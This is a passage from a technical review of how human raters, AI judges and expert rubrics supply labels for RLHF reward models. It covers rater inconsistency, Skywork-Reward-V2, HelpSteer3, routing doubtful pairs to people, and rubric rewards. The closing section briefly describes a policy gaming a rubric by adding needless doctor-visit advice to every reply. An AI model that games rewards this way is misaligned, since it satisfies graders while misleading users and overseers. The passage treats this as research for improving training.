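- to the same answers in a different order, and
- to different items that involve the same value.

They applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers. The team found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

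The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases. In 14 others, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and such an answer can look balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes in carrying out the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. Because the team selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't describe ratings in general.

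Random scores for "Hello" also do little harm. If raters choose at random between two equally good greetings, the reward model correctly learns that they are equal. The team's results on PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, are more worrying. In 16.7% of cases where the researchers judged two requests to mean the same thing, the same person's scores for them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both, but a layperson might not, so ignorance may explain some of these differences.

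On average, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When the team removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. The filter may favour raters who score most requests as harmful, because scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary. A rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Removing raters also changes some close votes by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

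They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers cannot screen out inconsistent raters in advance and have to repeat items to find them. This is difficult when each rater labels few examples. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), about 1,000 crowdworkers labelled the public dataset HelpSteer2, averaging 75 examples each. Repeating 5% of those would give about four repeats per person, too few to judge anyone's consistency.

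Asking raters the same question twice also doesn't show whether they understand it differently from each other. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every test of self-consistency.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether either of those two raters is wrong depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, with the authority to make decisions that the developer has agreed to respect. Each role calls for different people and a different test of quality.

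| Role | Example | Whom to hire | Test of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would | Match with the developer's gold labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with the relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat words from a popular song? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | How closely the results reflect the community's views |
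| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | A random, representative group | Fair selection, and a developer that accepts the result |

Coyne argues against using gold labels or agreement rates for the last two rows. The tests listed in those rows follow from the account of what gives such raters their standing. Suppose 60 of 100 raters find a song lyric offensive and the developer does not. If the raters' role is to extend the developer's judgement, 60 of them are wrong. If their answers are evidence about the community, nobody is wrong and the correct label is 60%. If they have authority and decide by majority, the developer should treat the lyric as offensive despite disagreeing.

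Coyne sees InstructGPT's screened raters as extensions of OpenAI's researchers, and Anthropic's loosely managed raters in 2022 as sources of evidence. Mixing these roles causes problems. For example, a company that wants to learn community standards but dismisses raters who disagree with its researchers loses the information it is paying for. Instructions can also leave the role unclear. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to apply, and Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement rates.

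Coyne therefore recommends a separate process for each quality that a developer wants to teach. For the psychiatrists, this would mean that if they are extending the company's judgement, the company decides whether a reminder is compulsory. If they are providing evidence about what helps patients, researchers should check their views against patient outcomes. Three psychiatrists could hardly have the authority to decide on the public's behalf. Coyne acknowledges that separate processes don't settle how to weigh the qualities against each other.

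### Separating error from disagreement

Repeated items can help to estimate how much disagreement is real. Suppose raters reverse themselves on 18% of repeated comparisons, as they would if each verdict departed from their actual view 10% of the time. Two raters who hold the same view will then disagree 18% of the time, and two with opposite views 82% of the time. If different raters disagree 34% of the time overall, the share d of pairs of raters with opposite views satisfies

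0.18(1 − d) + 0.82d = 0.34,

so d is 25%. Without the repeats, a developer could explain the same 34% by a 22% error rate and no real disagreement at all. More careful raters would reduce the 18% but not the 25%.

PRISM has some of the data needed for such an estimate, because it links every score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it and contains some repeats. But participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom scored the same answer. A fuller test would have everyone score the same set of answers, then score some of them again later. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to show that the choice of people matters when developers set a model's norms.

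Raters' backgrounds can also help show whether disagreement is purely random error, which should not depend on who someone is. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. But in PluriHarms, such factors hardly predicted how often raters contradicted themselves. Together these results suggest that differences between groups are not just carelessness. Groups could still differ because they understand a word such as "harmful" differently, which developers can check by asking raters to explain their choices.

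## 2025 to 2026: preference data checked by people with tools

Data companies dismiss raters who secretly use AI, but a developer can also give raters AI tools and set rules for using them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI did this. The team collected 40 million preference pairs that others had published. Language models had written prompts or answers in more than 99% of them, and the team used a small amount of human checking to decide which labels to trust.

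The best of the resulting reward models has 8 billion parameters and averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which is almost nine times larger.

### How people and models divided the work

For each pair of answers, a language model first records the type of task, whether the question has an objective answer, how controversial it is and what a good answer needs, and writes a guideline for choosing between the two. A rater reads the pair and these notes, corrects any errors in the notes and picks the better answer. Raters must look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may consult leading AI assistants but may not leave the decision to them. The pairs that raters check form the gold set.

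The team then ran eight rounds of the same process. In each round, it trained a reward model on labels from AI judges, tested it on the gold set, and searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or predicted with low confidence. The team fetched up to eight similar pairs if the reward model gave the correct choice a probability of 50% or less, three at 70%, and one at 90%. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar gold pairs and their human labels as examples, and the team combined the models' votes.

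The loop covered about a million pairs, and a second stage dealt with the rest without human labelling. The team trained another reward model, the gold reward model, only on pairs that people had checked. The team kept a published label if the gold reward model agreed with it and either the main reward model or the AI judges did too. This left 26 million pairs. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept, and judged 92% of the labels it had marked for reversal to be wrong. Reversing rejected labels and adding those pairs back raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6.

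People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or under 2%. The true share may be much smaller, because fewer than 20 raters, including some of the researchers, together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the team's estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, those labels cost at most about $84,000.

### What the human checks added

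Liu and colleagues first tried adding 12 million unchecked pairs. With an early version of the dataset, this made the reward model no better than one trained on the small seed set, while adding checked data kept improving the reward model. If the errors in the unchecked pairs had been purely random, that many pairs should have helped a little. The pairs probably shared the same errors or repeated what the model had already learned from the seed set.

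The team could not repeat nine months of labelling for every variant, so it tested the parts of the method within the first round. It added a random sample of published pairs to the seed data and filtered the sample in different ways. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using judges without them.

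A separate test varied the help that raters received. The same raters labelled three sets of pairs, each with a similar mix of tasks.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain over seed data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Task description and guideline as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full rules, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same raters produced much more useful labels when they could look things up. This comparison comes close to isolating the quality of supervision, because the base model and training method also stayed the same. However, the three sets contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. That could explain most of the gap between the first two rows, but not the further 2.1 points in the last row.

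Because the two tests had different set-ups, subtracting one gain from the other does not show that unaided people beat AI judges by 0.3 points.

In a longer comparison over all eight rounds, filtering with human guidance brought the score to 79.0, while AI judges and a reward model without that guidance reached 74.2. Liu and colleagues report a gap of eight to nine points, but their figure includes the benefit of reversing rejected labels. Reversal added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, so the AI-only filter was apparently poor at telling wrong labels from doubtful ones.

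It is harder to say how much of this was human judgement. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their raters on mathematics and code, so a rater who consulted a model may often have passed on its answer. The team did not test search without AI, which would have separated the effect of search from that of AI.

The study compared several ways of relabelling the gold set. On objective questions, AI judges alone matched the gold labels 75% of the time, unaided people 81%, and AI judges given human guidance and similar gold examples 93%. But the raters had made the gold labels with AI help, so the comparison favours similar methods.

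Stronger AI judges might also do better alone. The team could not afford to run the best reasoning models of 2025 on all its data, and models have improved a great deal since. Raters prioritized objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs when they could not decide which response was better, so the results are weak evidence about matters of taste, where a search engine seldom helps.

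### What the benchmark scores measure

Liu and colleagues used seven benchmarks, each with its own ranking of answers that counts as correct.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning |
| RewardBench 2 | Harder choices, including the best of several answers, with new prompts written by people |
| PPE Preference | 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena |
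| PPE Correctness | Answers to questions with known solutions |
| RMB | 49 kinds of everyday task, mostly ranked by GPT-4 and checked by people |
| RM-Bench | Small inserted errors, with the wrong answer sometimes longer or better formatted |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on hard knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions |

Most of these rankings come from known solutions or AI ratings, so a higher average does not necessarily mean closer agreement with people. The original RewardBench is also much less useful now, because the best models exceed 95% and the correct and incorrect answers to its mathematics questions are formatted differently, which a reward model can learn to detect. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on the other benchmarks than those scoring about 80.

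The team therefore trained policies too. A version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four tests of answer quality before reinforcement learning. Its average fell to 31.6 after training with Skywork's previous reward model and rose to 40.9 with the new one, which is the same size. The new reward model did produce a better policy, but the two reward models' training data differed in amount as well as in how it was checked. Nobody trained policies with the reward models from the smaller tests, so the 3.2-point gain from better-equipped raters has been measured only on a benchmark.

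*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the reward model that was most accurate on fixed tests was not always the best one to train with, as Razin and colleagues' theory had predicted. Its experiments used generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement. In one comparison, a policy rewarded by a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that point, a policy rewarded by the same judge without special training stood at 542.

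### Specialists without AI tools

NVIDIA took the opposite approach to Skywork AI and banned language models from the labelling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Three to five raters labelled each pair and wrote a short reason, and they could search the internet.

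For each pair, the team kept the three labels that agreed most closely, and it dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. The published chance-corrected agreement of 0.89 is therefore partly a result of this filtering.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench when trained on HelpSteer2. With its successor, HelpSteer3, the best RM-Bench score was 82.4%, from training on the multilingual pairs alone, and the best JudgeBench score was 73.7%, from training on the English and coding pairs. Training on all the HelpSteer3 pairs together gave 78.5% and 68.9%, barely better than HelpSteer2, which is less than a quarter of the size.

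The reward models trained on the two parts learned different standards. When the wrong answer was made longer, the English model's accuracy fell by 24.8 percentage points and the multilingual model's by only 6.4. Different companies had managed the two groups of raters, and the prompts came from different sources. The raters' instructions also mattered. Raters of code were told to consider comments and style, and a reward model trained only on their labels did poorly on coding benchmarks that count only correctness. Even careful specialists can produce conflicting labels if they apply different standards.

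The benchmarks also did not predict which reward model would train the best policy. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. Its score rose to 69.8 with the multilingual reward model, 80.7 with an older NVIDIA reward model, and 87.0 with the English reward model. Yet the older model had scored only 70.7% on RM-Bench. Either RM-Bench or Arena Hard could be misleading here. AI models judge the Arena Hard answers and tend to favour long ones, as the English reward model did.

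Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, which human specialists labelled, and on other public datasets. Training on HelpSteer3 gave an average score of 68.2 across seven benchmarks, and training on a version of UltraFeedback labelled by GPT-4 gave 68.8. The specialists' labels gave no visible advantage on this measure, although the datasets also differ in size, prompts and answers.

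### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

Human labeling may be more useful if people label only the pairs that AI is likely to mislabel. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the results. They then looked for pairs where the reward model scored the answer GPT-4o had rejected much higher than the one it had chosen. These labels conflicted with GPT-4o's usual preferences and were probably mistakes.

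The method automatically reverses the most extreme of these labels and sends the next most suspicious to people. It leaves some doubtful labels out of the next round of training. It includes each human label four times so that the many AI labels do not outweigh it. Then it trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

The team tested this on Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, using human labels for 6% of the pairs in the first (about 9,700) and 7% in the second (about 6,500). It trained policies with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how often their answers beat the starting model's.

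| Source of labels | Win rate, Anthropic's dialogues | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on suspicious pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "human" labels in this experiment were the datasets' existing labels, altered without any new human labelling. The researchers trained a reward model on the existing labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which were 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of the summaries. The resulting labels are unusually easy for a reward model to predict, so the method may need more than 6% or 7% when real raters supply them. The reversals alone had raised the win rate on Anthropic's dialogues from 51.0% to 55.7%.

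The study also shows that good labels can make almost no difference, depending on how they are used. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method brought reward model accuracy on the dialogues to 87.7%. Accuracy was 75.8% when Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful ones, and 75.7% with no human labels.

Another way to route work is by the AI's confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged the accuracy of each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts served as its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

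People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, with an accuracy of 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using their verdicts for this 15% of the sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the evidence that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of the sentences they judged. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it reported results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

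A more basic weakness of routing by confidence is that people don't check the mistakes the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. Nobody checked the other 125 or so, which were more than half. Systematic errors are especially likely to be missed, because a model that always makes the same mistake tends to make it with high confidence.

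Developers can sometimes tell which pairs are hard without using an AI's judgments. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this for *VA-Judger*, a reward model for video with sound. They made easy pairs by matching clips from a strong generator with clips from a weak one, and hard pairs by matching clips from the same generator. In pilot tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices matched people's on 80% of the easy pairs but only 60% of the hard ones. The team therefore used Gemini to label all 4,390 easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones, so people supplied 68% of the labels. Training a generator with the finished reward model improved most of its automatic scores, and people liked its clips more.

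The best pairs to send to people also depend on whose preferences a model should learn. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had an AI predict the choices of many different users and asked for real labels where its predictions were probably worst. Since the true choice is unknown in advance, they estimated it from the average prediction μ of three other models. If the first AI gives one answer a probability p, its expected squared error is

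μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

If the AI is 90% sure and the other models also average 90%, the expected error is 0.09. If the other models average 40%, the expected error is 0.49, and a human label is much more useful. The method gives extra weight to users whose preferences the AI predicts badly and to any group the developer wants to favour.

Policies trained with real labels on 20% of comparisons predicted preferences well enough to close 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. The users in these policy experiments were invented characters with synthetic preferences, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well for people.

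### What reward models of 2026 learn from

Developers still use human labels, often from the same datasets. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mixture. *ReflectRM* (2026) also uses HelpSteer3, without the pairs that the base model always judged correctly, and tries its method on Skywork's data as well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses people's written comments, which contain more information than a choice between two answers.

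Other work trains reward models without labelled pairs. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model on its own judgements, rewarding it for consistency, and reports the best results in its comparison without any human-labelled training data. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' responses in real conversations, and the model matches or beats conventional ones on benchmarks. The feedback still comes from people, but nobody pays or instructs them, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that users' approval can mislead.

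These results weaken the claim that reward models need purpose-made human labels to score well, but they don't show that reward models built without those labels train equally good policies.

### Spending a fixed budget

More unchecked preference pairs seem to be the worst thing to buy, even when they are nearly free. Improving the prompts may be a better use of the money. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite vague instructions before a model answered them, for about a quarter of a cent each. This raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO from 11.9% to 18.8%, without any human labels. Developers should probably fix unclear prompts this way before paying people to compare the bad answers they lead to.

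As with specialists, slower and better-equipped raters are worth the extra money mainly when quick raters make systematic errors. Unaided raters disagreed with Skywork's gold labels on 19% of objective pairs and 24% of subjective ones. If those errors were random, about three or four quick labels would be worth one perfect label. The quick labels could also cost less in total, since the team's most expensive labels cost seven times as much as its cheapest. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of labels at equal budgets, so a developer would have to try both on a few thousand pairs.

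For planning, the team suggests prices of $0.50 for each pair checked by a person, $0.05 for each AI label made with gold examples and $0.01 for each automatically filtered pair. In its example, 50,000 human checks and 500,000 AI labels use up the whole $50,000 budget, leaving no money for the several million filtered pairs also included.

A smaller plan may be enough, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 pairs from the filtered data beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. At the same prices, 50,000 human checks and 240,000 AI labels would cost $37,000. Nobody has tested a gold set this small, and Skywork's full gold set helped filter those 290,000 pairs, so most of the remaining $13,000 should go to more human checks where the AI labels look doubtful. About $500 of the $13,000 would pay people to check a random sample of 1,000 pairs that the AI labelled confidently.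 If 8% of those labels were wrong, the sample would measure the error rate to within two percentage points and show which kinds of mistake the routing misses.

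## 2025 to 2026: rubrics written by experts

A preference label records which answer a specialist chose, but not why. If specialists write their reasons as a rubric, an LLM judge can apply it to any number of new answers. A rubric usually applies to a single question, whereas a constitution sets out general principles for every request. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to educational testing.

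### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a headache, and an expert writes four criteria for the answer. The last one describes a dangerous mistake, so its weight is negative. The judge checks the answer against each criterion separately.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause bleeding | +5 | yes | no | no |
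| Suggests paracetamol | +3 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +2 | no | yes | no |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −4 | no | yes | yes |
| Sum | | 8 | 1 | −4 |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The scores follow the formula that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, use in their software for rubric scoring:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

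The formula raises negative scores to 0. Answer C therefore scores the same as a refusal that meets none of the criteria, and the policy doesn't learn that dangerous advice is worse than no advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rewarding answers for avoiding such mistakes. If "avoids recommending ibuprofen" earns four points, the maximum rises to 14 and the three answers score 0.86, 0.36 and 0. But a refusal now scores 0.29 without helping the user.

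The scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It draws several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that this happens often when the reward is all-or-nothing. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, all eight answers in a group fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A rubric can give failed answers different amounts of partial credit, so the policy can still learn which one came closest.

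### Health questions and complicated instructions

Many rubric experiments rely on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Its roughly 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation, cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following.

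*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether such specific criteria help a judge. Qwen models of several sizes were better at choosing a physician's answer over a poor one when they had the rubric for that question than when they had shared criteria or none. The judges often found that both answers met the shared criteria. However, a model had written the poor answers by following rubrics from unrelated questions, so they would be easy to detect with the question's own rubric.

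For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions, each working from a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, instead of adding up separate scores for each criterion.

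This policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o mini also judged the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have learned to suit that judge. But the policy also gained 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test scored without a judge. It only slightly outperformed a policy whose judge saw the reference answer but no rubric, so much of the benefit may have come from the reference answers.

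*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applied rubrics to complicated instructions. Experts hired through the data company Surge wrote 1,645 prompts and up to 20 criteria for each, keeping only prompts on which a model failed. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would pass about 68% of prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria. GPT-5's pass rate averaged 77.9% across the benchmark's three categories of prompt.

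Experts could not write rubrics for all the prompts needed in training. The team therefore trained one model on a small set of expert rubrics to write more, and another on human verdicts to check answers against the rubrics. Training Llama 4 Maverick this way raised its AdvancedIF score by 6.7 percentage points. The trained checker worked better than an ordinary LLM judge, so the human verdicts were useful as well as the expert criteria.

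### Can models write their own criteria?

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a human-written rubric improves a judge's accuracy. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, and annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written, or with the human one. The table shows the accuracy of five of the seven judges.

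| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but the other six judges gained less than seven. Replacing their own rubrics with human ones added 22 to 28 points, about 26 on average.

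The models' rubrics often missed the most important requirement. One user asked what 120,000 would earn over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that had assumed 3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the models' criteria matched none of the human ones.

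Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is writing criteria. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% when it used more compute to sample more of its own rubrics, but rose from 75.4% to 85.3% when it was given eight human criteria instead of two.

The size of the gap partly reflects how the team chose the pairs. It kept pairs with demanding instructions, faulty reasoning, or a worse answer that looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek did worse than chance on these pairs. Human rubrics would probably add less on ordinary pairs, where the better answer usually looks better too.

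People also supplied both the rubrics and the correct labels, so a human rubric may help partly by revealing what the labellers liked. For example, some users would rather have a calculation that assumes a rate of 3%, and clearly says so, than be asked for the rate. A model-written rubric that rewards the calculation conflicts with the labellers' preference, but it doesn't necessarily reflect bad judgement.

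But taste probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Human rubrics raised DeepSeek's accuracy by about 34 points on both science and programming, where taste matters less, and by only 18 points on general chat. So the result still supports the claim that these models wrote poor criteria for difficult pairs. A second group of people could test the role of taste by writing rubrics independently. If their rubrics also raised the judges' accuracy to about 85%, the first group's tastes could not be the main reason for the gap.

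Even with better criteria, the judges would still make mistakes. With human rubrics, they chose the wrong answer in at least 15% of pairs. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar error rate on chemistry exams, where Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of the human graders' verdicts on individual criteria. Giving it five graded examples per question raised this to 80.7%, so a little human grading can improve the judge without changing the rubric.

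### Generated rubrics in training

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about model-written criteria in *RUBAS*. They trained AI agents to use tools safely, with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote for 2,353 tasks. On 200 of these tasks, they compared scores from model-written rubrics with scores from a version that people had revised. The average difference for GPT-5.1 was 0.115, slightly less than the 0.120 by which its own rubrics varied when it wrote them five times. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter.

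This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people had revised rubrics rather than written them from scratch, and a reviewer may not notice a missing criterion. The team had also already chosen four things to score (tool choice, the inputs given to tools, the final response and helpfulness) and supplied templates for the criteria. For example, GPT-5.1 had to decide which tool a task required, and a program could then check whether the agent had called it. Deciding which tool is required is much easier than working out what an expert would want from an open-ended answer.

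Training with the rubrics did make agents safer. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score across four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, while training with the best simpler reward lowered it to 24.2%. But Loye and colleagues did not train an agent on the human-revised rubrics, so it is unknown whether those stricter rubrics would have worked better.

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) generated rubrics on a much larger scale, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn web documents and PDFs into 101,847 questions, each with a reference answer and about 11 weighted criteria. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.7 across seven benchmarks when trained on these rubrics, compared with 49.7 when trained to imitate the reference answers.

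The team also kept the questions and algorithm fixed and changed only the reward.

| Reward | HealthBench | Instruction following (IFEval) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Comparison with the reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Generated rubric for each question | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

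The question-specific rubrics were best for following instructions, where a model can find most of the criteria in the prompt. On HealthBench they did worse than no rubric. This may be partly because the general rubric covered qualities such as accuracy and completeness, which HealthBench also measures. Still, the result fits the finding from RubricBench that models often miss what experts consider important. Li and colleagues did not compare their rubrics with human ones, so *ARES* shows that generated rubrics can be useful on a large scale but not that they are as good as an expert's.

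### Policies trained on human and generated rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues ran this comparison. They used different kinds of reward to train policies on 3,500 HealthBench questions, then tested the policies on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
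| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than the rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, even though physicians had also written the test's criteria, which should have given their rubrics an advantage. The 1.1-point difference between the two is probably too small to matter. In another of the team's experiments, rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored 37.2%, although the recipe was apparently the same.

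Human knowledge may still have entered the rubrics through the reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a substitute for expert guidance. If so, an expert who writes a good answer might contribute as much as one who writes a rubric. Better models also seem to rely less on reference answers when they write rubrics. A policy trained on rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, almost the same as one trained on the physicians' rubrics.

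This near-tie seems hard to reconcile with the 26-point gap on RubricBench. One explanation is that the small policy made many obvious mistakes that even an incomplete rubric could catch. As a policy improves, more of its bad answers will look good, like the ones Zhang and colleagues selected. Expert criteria may therefore matter more for the strongest models, but nobody has repeated the comparison with such a model. A repeat should also have other physicians judge the answers blind, so that the result does not depend on either set of criteria.

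Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that the training method can matter more than how specific the rubric is. They condensed HealthBench's criteria into 13 general ones. Training Qwen3-4B with the physicians' rubric for each question raised its score by 13.5%, while a fixed rubric used in the usual way raised it by 8.3%. Introducing the 13 general criteria one at a time and having the judge compare answers in pairs raised it by 14.6%. On the subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed, this method gained 25.4%, compared with 10.5% for the question-specific rubrics. The general criteria still drew on the physicians' work, so the experiment does not show that a developer could do without it.

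In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard described a method that needs far less expert time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether a query kept the important names and dates. They then used these criteria to train a small model to rewrite queries.

| Method | Searches with the answer in the top three results |
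|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on an all-or-nothing reward | 68.0% |
| Trained on a graded search reward | 71.9% |
| Trained on the graded reward and the expert rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 6%, but this is relative to the all-or-nothing reward, which made searches worse than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric to the graded reward gained about two points. The researchers designed the method for finance but tested it on Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions. They also did not test a rubric written by a model, which could probably have suggested criteria as general as these four. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric helps, but not that experts had to write it.

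### Gaming a rubric

A policy can learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers. In the warfarin example, it could add a sentence about seeing a doctor to every reply, even when the user didn't need to see one.

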